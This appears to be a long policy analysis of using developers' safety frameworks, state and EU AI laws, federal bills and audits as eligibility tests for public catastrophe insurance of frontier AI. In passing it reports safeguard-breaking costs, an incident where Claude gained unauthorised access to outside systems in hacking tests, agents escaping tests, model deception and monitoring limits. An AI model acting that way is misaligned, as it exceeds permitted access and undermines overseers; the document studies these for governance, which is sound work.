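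In return, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. It will still delay a highly capable model if Anthropic clearly leads the field, or if all its close competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider a pause. If the risk from the whole industry is high, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk, but it must publish its reasoning. If that argument is important to the decision, the board and the Trust must also approve.

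That is a poor basis for public cover, though it may be a sensible way for a company to decide whether a pause would help the world. The state pays for the whole loss, so taxpayers would owe the same $80 billion after an accident whether or not a rival's model could have caused it.

Smaller revisions matter too. In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its "ASL-3" security standard had to withstand. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, so theft by a few employees would add little. That reasoning may be correct, but the company made the change in the same month it put the standard into effect.

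In April and July 2026, Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it says has been hard to define. On November 10 it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) notes that, according to a document dated the day before, Anthropic's newest released model had not met it. Both statements can be true, because the investor announcement was based on expected progress and the document covered one model. A law that relied on the threshold would have to specify which statement counts.

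OpenAI loosened its release rule in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". It would now release "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the same revision as strengthening what safeguards must achieve. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework again in August 2026.

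OpenAI (2026) has also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European law. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further than those laws require. Anthropic has a similar pair of documents. If a scheme doesn't specify which document it requires, developers will submit the narrower one.

Google DeepMind's latest revision went mostly the other way. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added a new class of capability levels to track and a higher security standard. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers it an improvement overall, but finds that the governance section is thin and that the company still mostly judges itself.

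In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, would rather a company be honest about its limits than make commitments it won't keep, but it worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That worry is more serious for an eligibility test, because a developer that quietly lowers its own standard would still comply with it.

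### Outside grades and disputed promises

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades AI companies twice a year. For its summer 2026 index, seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas, and Anthropic led in five of them (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). The index also found that the industry as a whole falls short on existential threats (AFP, 2026, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*), so even the highest-graded company might be a bad risk for taxpayers.

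METR's comparison is closer to a check of minimum content. It records which elements each company's framework includes, but not whether the company acts on them. All 12 companies say who is accountable and how they will update the framework. Only eight describe conditions under which they would halt development, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities when they test it.

In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards themselves, measuring what an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, was the third frontier developer to adopt a safety framework.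 The result does not necessarily mean that it broke its own rules, because developers tie their strongest safeguards to thresholds that a model may not have reached. But the result is much better evidence of how Gemini would fare against an attacker than anything in the framework.

Few breaches have been documented, and one of the clearest accounts is Anthropic's review of the first year of its own policy, included in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). By October 2024, the company had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced a set of required test tasks without updating the policy, and left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It also hadn't designed the tests in one area to show the required safety margin. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal and then relaxed the rules, for example by extending the interval between tests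 from three months to six.

The company may well have been right that rushed tests were worse, but an insurer would still notice that the company both missed the deadline and decided the deadline was too strict.

Outsiders who suspect a breach of a safety framework could also find that the company lacks the facts and interprets its own rule. Both problems arose in a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, which are separate from its safety framework. The index reviewers criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he didn't know how the military had used the system. According to Krishan, he added that even such a use wouldn't have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

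### Why a cautious developer would promise little

Suppose that a developer loses its cover for a year whenever it breaks its own framework. If *V* is the yearly value of the cover and *b* is the chance that the developer falls short of a particular promise, making that promise costs it on average

b × V

Public cover was worth $80 million a year to the $300 billion company in the earlier example. If the company promises to protect its models from the best state hackers and has a 10% chance of falling short each year, the promise has an expected cost of $8 million a year. It could avoid that cost by doing the same security work without the promise. Its lawyers would advise it to remove the promise, and companies would drop the most ambitious promises first because those have the highest *b*.

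Compulsory insurance makes this worse, because it raises *V* to the value of being allowed to operate. Even a poor developer would then have a strong reason to publish only commitments it was certain to meet.

Anthropic has said that when it found the safeguards for its most advanced models too hard to achieve alone, it could have defined them so that compliance was easy. It decided that this would betray the purpose of its policy, and made the safeguards recommendations for the industry instead. The pressure to define safeguards loosely existed even with no insurance at stake, and a scheme that cancelled cover for broken promises would add to it.

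Reputation, by contrast, can reward a company for making ambitious promises. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that rivals become more interested in a safety practice once job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of it. But this incentive works best while failure brings only some embarrassment. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of matching all its outside testers combined at finding weaknesses in its filters, and said it had only "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October, almost three months early. A company would be unwise to publish such a goal if its cover depended on the result.

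### A minimum content set by the scheme

The government could write the minimum itself, so that a developer couldn't qualify by promising little. Officials would also have to ignore broken promises above the minimum when they decide on cover, or developers would still be worse off for promising more. A government minimum would help with Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, because every developer in the scheme would have to meet the same standard, although rivals abroad might remain outside the scheme.

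The hard part is deciding what the test should require. If the government required only what all 12 companies in METR's comparison already have, the test would include an accountable person and a process for updates, but no condition for halting development. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is more demanding. It consists of defences that at least some developers already use in their products, so the others can't easily call it impossible to meet. But a minimum built this way can't include protection that nobody has yet achieved, which the most dangerous models may need.

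The government also has to choose between requiring a list of controls and asking developers to argue that their models are safe enough. Officials can check a list fairly easily, but Anthropic gave up detailed lists for future models because it found them "overly rigid". It now thinks a developer should make a strong argument that its models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Developers can adapt an argument as the technology changes, but somebody has to decide whether it is good enough, and Anthropic concedes that views on what makes a good risk assessment may differ widely. It says outside bodies should ultimately decide. In November 2026 Amodei called for laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing.

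I expect the argument to work better for the newest models and the list for familiar dangers, where officials can compare peers' defences.

Whichever form it takes, the scheme has to control the definitions. Otherwise a developer could rewrite a threshold as its models approach it and postpone the safeguards without breaking a rule, even if each revision is well meant. The government would need its own technical staff to set the thresholds, approve changes to them and decide when a model has crossed one. It would also need auditors with enough access to check what developers report. It could build on the frameworks that laws in California, New York and the European Union already require developers to publish.

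## California, New York, Illinois and EU rules as ready-made standards

A government could use existing rules as its eligibility test instead of writing its own. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, and the European Union has a code of practice for companies that must obey its AI Act. A scheme could cover any developer that complies with one of these.

How well these rules would work as an eligibility test depends on whether they apply to every developer the backstop would cover, whether they set a level of safety or only require disclosure, whether anyone checks compliance, and whether an insurer would learn something it could use. Legislators wrote them mainly to inform regulators and the public, so a law can serve that purpose well and still be a poor eligibility test.

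### What the rules require

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois then adopted most of its definitions and duties. All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They call a frontier developer "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

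Signing the EU code is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter sets out how signatories can meet the AI Act's duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to harm public safety, the economy or society on a large scale. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way.

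| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | Much the same | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to deal with systemic risk |
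| What they send to officials | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement | The full framework and a full report on each model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
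| Outside review | None | None | Annual compliance audit | Independent tests of the model, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Dates | In force since January 1, 2026 | Signed in December 2025, amended in March 2026, in force from January 1, 2027 | Signed in July 2026, in force from January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | The Act's duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |

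The final version of New York's RAISE Act omits the annual independent audit that an early draft would have required, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* likewise describes the Illinois audit as having "no analog in California or New York law". Some commentary, such as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, still lists audits among the RAISE Act's duties.

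The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks and transparency, describes any material departures, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The developer has 30 days to publish the report with redactions. The audit covers only the frameworks and transparency section, not the separate duty to report incidents.

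The EU code requires signatories, in addition to running their own tests, to have qualified independent evaluators test the model itself for each systemic risk. Signatories can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. They can also go without them if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but they must then treat the missing tests as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, they must give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards, so that testing can continue.

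A government running a backstop would want both compliance audits and model testing. Before the Hugging Face break-in, an Illinois auditor might have found OpenAI in full compliance, since the company reported no breach of its framework. A tester with access to the models might have seen how well they could hack but missed that the company wasn't monitoring every test run.

### Who falls outside the rules

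The state laws require the least of the developers that should most concern a public reinsurer. The judgment-proof start-up discussed earlier, worth $5 billion, is an example. If it trains a frontier model and has less than $500 million in revenue, it must publish a short transparency report with each model and report critical incidents, but it doesn't have to write a safety framework. In California and Illinois, it would face no civil penalty for neglecting these duties, because the penalties apply only to large developers. A reinsurance scheme that required only compliance with SB 53 would admit this company almost automatically.

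Revenue is a poor guide to danger. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 commentary on federal AI bills, criticises an earlier federal draft under which a lab with plenty of capital but no revenue could have trained frontier models without any obligations. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, defines a large developer as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and has more than $50 million in revenue. This covers most well-funded start-ups, but a lab with no revenue would still have only the basic duties.

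Thresholds based on computing power also miss some dangerous models. California's legislators conceded in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

The EU threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue condition, and the Commission can add models below it. But signing the code is optional. Meta refused in 2025, so a scheme that accepted only signatories would exclude one of the largest frontier developers. To admit Meta, officials would have to decide for themselves whether its other evidence was as good.

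Illinois offers one useful tool for enrolment. From January 2027, every large frontier developer operating in the state must file a disclosure statement naming its major owners and pay a share of the cost of running the law. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. An industry pool that bills every member after an accident would need the same kind of register.

### Duties to describe and limits on risk

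A large developer in California must describe how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and decides whether to release a model, but the law puts no limit on how dangerous the model may be. As with a voluntary framework, a company could set its thresholds too high to matter and still comply.

The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to changes, and the amended law has no such ban.

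An insurer would share her objection. An official can't measure "unreasonable risk" before an accident, and developers would dispute every refusal of coverage. But lawmakers removed the limit instead of defining it, so New York, like California, requires developers to describe their safety practices but sets no limit on risk.

The EU code comes closer to setting a limit on risk. Signatories must decide in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within that level. They write the criteria themselves but must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under the Act, the Commission can require more safeguards or have a model withdrawn from the market.

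The state laws also cover only certain disasters. A "catastrophic risk" must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

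The $30 billion accident described earlier, in which a flaw corrupts records at thousands of hospitals and banks, probably involves none of these, because nobody built a weapon and the model neither attacked anyone nor escaped. A developer could comply fully with all three state laws without ever considering such an accident. A backstop that used one of these laws as its standard would therefore have to exclude such losses or add a condition about ordinary defects in widely used models.

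The EU definition of systemic risk is wider. The code names four such risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), but signatories must also look for others, including risks to public safety. Correlated failure in hospitals would be a reasonable candidate.

### Inspection matters more than fines

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. Nobody inspects the company routinely, so the attorney general would probably learn of a breach from an accident or an employee. The law protects employees who report breaches.

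New York has a stronger starting point because its law gives enforcement and broad rulemaking powers to the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurance companies. The Department could learn a lot about frontier developers and pass the relevant parts to people who already know how to price risk. But the law doesn't require it to inspect anyone.

The state fines are small compared with what a developer could save by breaking its commitments. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue saves $50 million by skipping security work that its framework promises. California can fine it up to $1 million per violation, and the maximum for a first violation is no higher in New York or Illinois. The EU can fine it up to $600 million. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the expected fine for a single violation is at most $100,000 in California and $60 million in the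 EU, so only the EU's maximum fine would outweigh the saving.

Losing public cover would hurt a company more than a state fine, since the cover was worth $80 million a year to the $300 billion company in the earlier example. At the same one-in-ten chance of detection, that company would risk an average loss of $8 million to save $50 million. The threat of losing a year's cover would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 62.5% (50 divided by 80). A scheme that adopted SB 53 would therefore add a much larger penalty to a law that has almost no inspection.

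### What reaches an insurer

Most of the useful information goes to officials in confidence. The public transparency report lists the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role. Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use go to the state, where they are exempt from public records requests.

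Illinois officials are allowed to pass incident reports to the federal government, so a federal backstop could ask for them. That permission doesn't mention the summaries of internal risk. California will publish anonymised incident figures every year from 2027, and Illinois will do so from 2029. Those figures could help price the pool as a whole, but they wouldn't help show which members are careful.

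Even complete incident reports would leave out most near misses. In the Illinois text, which follows California's closely, the theft of a model or loss of control over one counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI probably had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in under California's SB 53, because it injured nobody. Insurers have little evidence besides such near misses for pricing a catastrophe that has never happened.

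The EU code does better here because signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. These include cases in which a model copies itself out of the company's control. Signatories' reports on each model are also the most detailed, with test results, the reasons for accepting the remaining risk and any reports by outside evaluators. The public gets at most summaries of these documents, which go to the AI Office in full.

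| | Covers every developer in the backstop? | Sets a level of safety? | Does anyone check? | Would an insurer learn something useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, the framework duty has a revenue threshold | No | Only in response to a suspected breach | A little, from public summaries |
| New York | No, for the same reason | No | A regulator can, but no audit | A little, and more if the regulator demands it |
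| Illinois | No, for the same reason | No | Yes, an outside auditor from 2028 | Some, from redacted audits of internal controls |
| EU code | More of them, but signing is optional | Partly, by the developer's own criteria | Yes, the AI Office and outside evaluators | Most, if the developer shares its full reports |

### A developer that complies with SB 53 applies for cover

A hypothetical developer with $2 billion in revenue and one frontier model on the market has met every duty in SB 53 and applies for public cover. The officials who run the scheme would start with its website.

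They find a framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, protection against theft, incident response and risks from the company's own use of its models. The company revised the framework in the spring and published its reasons. According to the transparency report's summary of tests for catastrophic risk, the model stayed below the biological weapons threshold and one outside firm took part in the testing. Court records show that California has never sued the company.

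Officials can learn from the company's published framework which dangers it claims to watch for and who inside it is responsible. They can also compare its conduct with its promises and hold it to them, since California law forbids a large developer from making materially false statements about how it follows its framework.

Officials still can't confirm that the company has met every duty, as the case assumes. The state issues no certificate of compliance, so only the company knows. A developer that stopped following its framework a year ago could have an identical website. Officials also can't tell whether the biological threshold is sensible, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, or how often its safeguards fail. They have no estimate of the chance of a $100 billion accident, because the law doesn't require developers to produce one.

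Some of the missing facts are on file elsewhere in the government. California's Office of Emergency Services may have incident reports and quarterly summaries from the company. If the company's agents have broken out of a test three times without hurting anyone, though, the Office may have no record of it.

The scheme could close part of the gap by requiring applicants to submit the full framework without redactions, copies of everything they sent to state officials, a list of near misses and a declaration signed by the chief executive. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime, so the declaration would carry much more legal risk than a statement on a web page. Officials would then have a signed account of what the company knows, but someone would still have to examine the company and test the model to learn whether the account is true and the safeguards are good enough.

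### Three federal bills

Congress could set a national standard for a federal backstop to use, but none of its three main proposals for frontier AI has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Its sponsors introduced it in July 2026, and the House referred it to committee the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote it with Republican Jay Obernolte, released a summary of a revised version on November 19, with the full text still to come. Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of the revised version. Hashim and colleagues describe the act as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

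The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version in more detail. Large developers would publish a framework and undergo an annual audit, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. At the maximum penalty, the developer that saved $50 million on security would owe that much after 50 days of a single violation. The very largest developers would also hire a licensed verification body to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the summary defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk.

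That definition would suit a regulator better than an insurer. Suppose a model brings $10 billion a year in benefits and has a 1-in-20 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected loss is $5 billion a year, so the model passes. If private insurers and the industry pay the first $20 billion of that loss and the state pays the rest, the state's expected cost is $4 billion a year. The benefits go to the developer and its customers, and the state would recover some of them only through taxes or a premium.

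Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with private verification bodies doing the checking. If it became law, a backstop would hardly need its own eligibility test. It could cover every approved model, much as Price-Anderson covers every licensed reactor.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19. Models would have to meet government standards, and government evaluators working inside AI companies would test them before the companies used or released them. Of the standards considered here, this is the clearest case of an outside authority setting the level of safety.

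The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Like strict liability, this could make public cover more valuable to rich developers. However, most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors of all three will have to start again in the next Congress.

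Under a White House accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). That is a year before the Illinois audits begin. But the accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), so a company that ignored the deadline would break no law, and the reinsurance scheme would have nothing to enforce.

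### When the borrowed law changes

If a federal program uses a state law as its eligibility test, that test can change within months without a vote in Congress. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and the amended text on March 27, 2026, before either version had taken effect. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. If Congress had passed a backstop in January for developers that "comply with the RAISE Act", the federal test would have lost that ban by April.

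Congress could avoid this by freezing the text as it stood on a given date. The scheme would then keep its standard even if New York weakened or repealed the law. But after a repeal, the state would no longer collect incident reports or sue companies over false statements, so the scheme would have to hire its own people to do both. The frozen 10²⁶ threshold may also miss dangerous models if developers learn to train them with less computing power, and only Congress could lower it.

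Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, would remove several standards at once, because developers would no longer have to obey the state laws. The federal government could still require the same conduct from companies that want its cover, but it would need to write the duties into the scheme's own rules instead of requiring compliance with a state law such as SB 53.

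The risk of federal preemption grew and then receded within six months in 2026. In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year block on state AI laws, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Their July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that a September Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

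As of December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bills have to start over in January, so the new drafts could bring preemption back.

Congress can't preempt the EU code, but it also has no power to amend it. European officials could relax the code to help European companies, or tighten it in ways unrelated to American losses, and an American scheme that relied on it would have to accept the changes or stop using the code.

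Illinois has a clause that deals with most of these problems. A developer may satisfy the state law by complying with a federal one, but only if the Illinois emergency management agency has listed that federal law. To qualify, the federal law must require incident reporting and independent audits at least as strictly as the state does, and must aim to control catastrophic risk in a similar way. If the federal law stops meeting those conditions, the agency must update its guidance. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rules also violates the Illinois law.

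A backstop could use the same design in reverse. Congress would write the conditions into the scheme, and an agency would list the state, federal or foreign laws that meet them. The conditions could include a safety framework from every frontier developer regardless of revenue, an outside check, and full reports to the scheme on incidents and near misses. No law in force in December 2026 would qualify. California could come close by adding an audit and dropping its revenue threshold. Until then, developers there would have to supply the missing evidence themselves. If a state later weakened its law, the agency would remove it from the list without changing the conditions for cover.

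## What an audit of a frontier developer can and cannot see

The developer with $2 billion in revenue has now given officials a signed account of its safety work, and they need someone to check it. They want to know whether the company follows its own rules, whether its security works, how its model behaves in tests, and how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. An auditor can say fairly firmly whether the company follows its rules. The evidence is weakest on the chance of a catastrophe, the risk a public reinsurer would take on.

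### Four things an auditor can examine

An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules by comparing the date of a safety test with the deadline in the framework, reading the minutes of the meeting that approved a release, and asking the people present how they decided. An outsider with access to Anthropic's records could have found the tests that it finished three days late in its policy's first year. A company's description of its own practices is much weaker evidence than its records. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

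An auditor can test security controls directly. It can ask who is able to copy a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, and then check the logs to see who did. It can also hire hackers to try to break in. If they succeed, the auditor has found a weakness, but if they fail, it learns only that these hackers couldn't get in during the time they had. The UK government reported in December 2025 that its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried, although the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The hours experts need are a useful measure of how strong a safeguard is, but a better-funded attacker may have months.

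Controls can also lapse without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that one of the classifiers it uses to screen requests had a gap for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is on the company's latest assessment. An auditor might have found the gap by sampling the classifier's logs, but would not have found it by reading only the policy.

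Tests of a model's behaviour produce exact counts, such as how often the model helps with a simulated cyberattack. But to estimate from those counts how the model will behave with millions of customers, an auditor has to make assumptions about how customers and attackers behave, and often can't check those assumptions.

Nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe, so companies make arguments about it instead. Anthropic's August 2026 case on misaligned models uses eight claims, including that its safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment. An auditor can examine the evidence for each claim, but a word like "likely" doesn't specify a probability. If one reader takes it to mean 60% and another 90%, the implied chance that the safeguards fail is 40% for the first and 10% for the second, which makes the state's expected bill four times as large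 under the first reading.

### From public documents to internal records

How much an auditor can learn depends on what the company lets them see. An auditor who sees only public documents is in the same position as the officials who started with the applicant's website.

The next step is to query the model, as a customer would. Auditors call this black-box access because they see only the model's inputs and outputs. Such access can show that a model will write working attack code. It is more useful if the company also supplies several versions of the model, lets the auditor read the model's written reasoning, and switches off the filters to show what the model could do if an attacker got past them.

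Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as samples of training logs and some of the model's internal calculations. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, and auditors can use it to look for abilities that a model doesn't show when simply asked.

Auditors can't learn much about a company from access to its model. They also need incident reports, records of how the company used its computers, and interviews with staff who can explain how decisions really get made. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows what such records can add. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that the search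 had missed a set of transcripts, and found a fourth case in them, from January.

The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Reviewing the flagged transcripts at one minute each would take a person about 77 years of full-time work, so an auditor working at this scale also has to rely on AI, possibly the AI whose conduct is in question.

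Developers have good reasons to limit auditors' access, because their files contain trade secrets and customers' data, and a stolen model would be dangerous. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, in which a small team reads a rival's secrets under strict controls and stays out of business decisions. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, have tried software that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

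### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor works from | What the auditor could conclude | What could still be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to the model, some internal documents, the company's own statements | The tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability in this system | Anything the company conceals, and problems in its other systems |
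| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Grey-box access, logs, decision records, staff interviews | The company followed its release process for this model, and its test results hold up when repeated | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs, skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models and records, with continuous monitoring | The company made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring tools, collusion among several parties |
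| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The same, plus hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The company complied, even if it had every reason to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if developers and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, with large investments. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading companies. Many of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, including METR and AIUC, so they have an interest in wider auditing, but they also say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are still out of reach.

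The price of an audit wouldn't deter a rich developer. For the $300 billion company in the earlier example, public cover is worth $80 million a year, and an AAL-2 audit would cost a little over 1% of that. For the start-up, whose cover is worth $5 million, the same audit would cost at least a fifth of that, before any spending on safety.

The levels measure the auditor's confidence in its conclusions, so an auditor could find with very high assurance that a company is reckless. A scheme that requires "an AAL-2 audit" without also setting a standard for developers to meet would therefore admit a company even if its audit found it reckless.

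An auditor can also wrongly extend a correct finding about one system to the whole company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's public products could have found the safeguards working and missed the internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An AAL-2 auditor might or might not have included such tests in the sample. Only an AAL-3 auditor would have the right to examine any system. A company can also protect the service its customers use but leave its training computers exposed, and a thief who steals the weights from those computers bypasses the product's filters.

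For this reason METR has started to assess whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) considers periodic reviews of this kind much more promising than checking one model on the day of its release.

### What a clean test proves

An auditor who runs a dangerous request 3,000 times and gets 3,000 refusals has a result that looks perfect. If the model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

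(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an auditor runs 3,000 trials and sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 3 ÷ 3,000, or about 0.1%. The true rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out rates below that bound. Over a million uses, a rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 failures. To lower the bound to one failure in a million uses, the auditor would need about three million clean trials.

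A test can easily miss a rare fault. A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without failing. If Astra's perfect record in OpenAI's bait tests came from 100 runs, it would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%.

The formula is also valid only if the trials are independent. An auditor might write 30 requests and run each one 100 times. If the wording largely determines whether the model refuses, the test has about 30 independent trials instead of 3,000, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to almost 10%.

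Real use also has to resemble the test, and it doesn't when attackers search for requests that work. If a model fails on 0.1% of an attacker's variations, a program that tries 3,000 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, which the attacker can then reuse and share. An average failure rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk from someone who is looking for failures.

Tests can still be useful to insurers. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to use test scores in place of claims data, much as cyber insurers use the results of simulated break-ins. That works for small, frequent losses. If each of the 1,000 possible failures costs a customer $100, the insurer faces a loss of up to $100,000 per million uses and can set a price. The tests would need to measure reliability as well as skill, since Trout and colleagues find that AI agents' capabilities are improving faster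 than their consistency.

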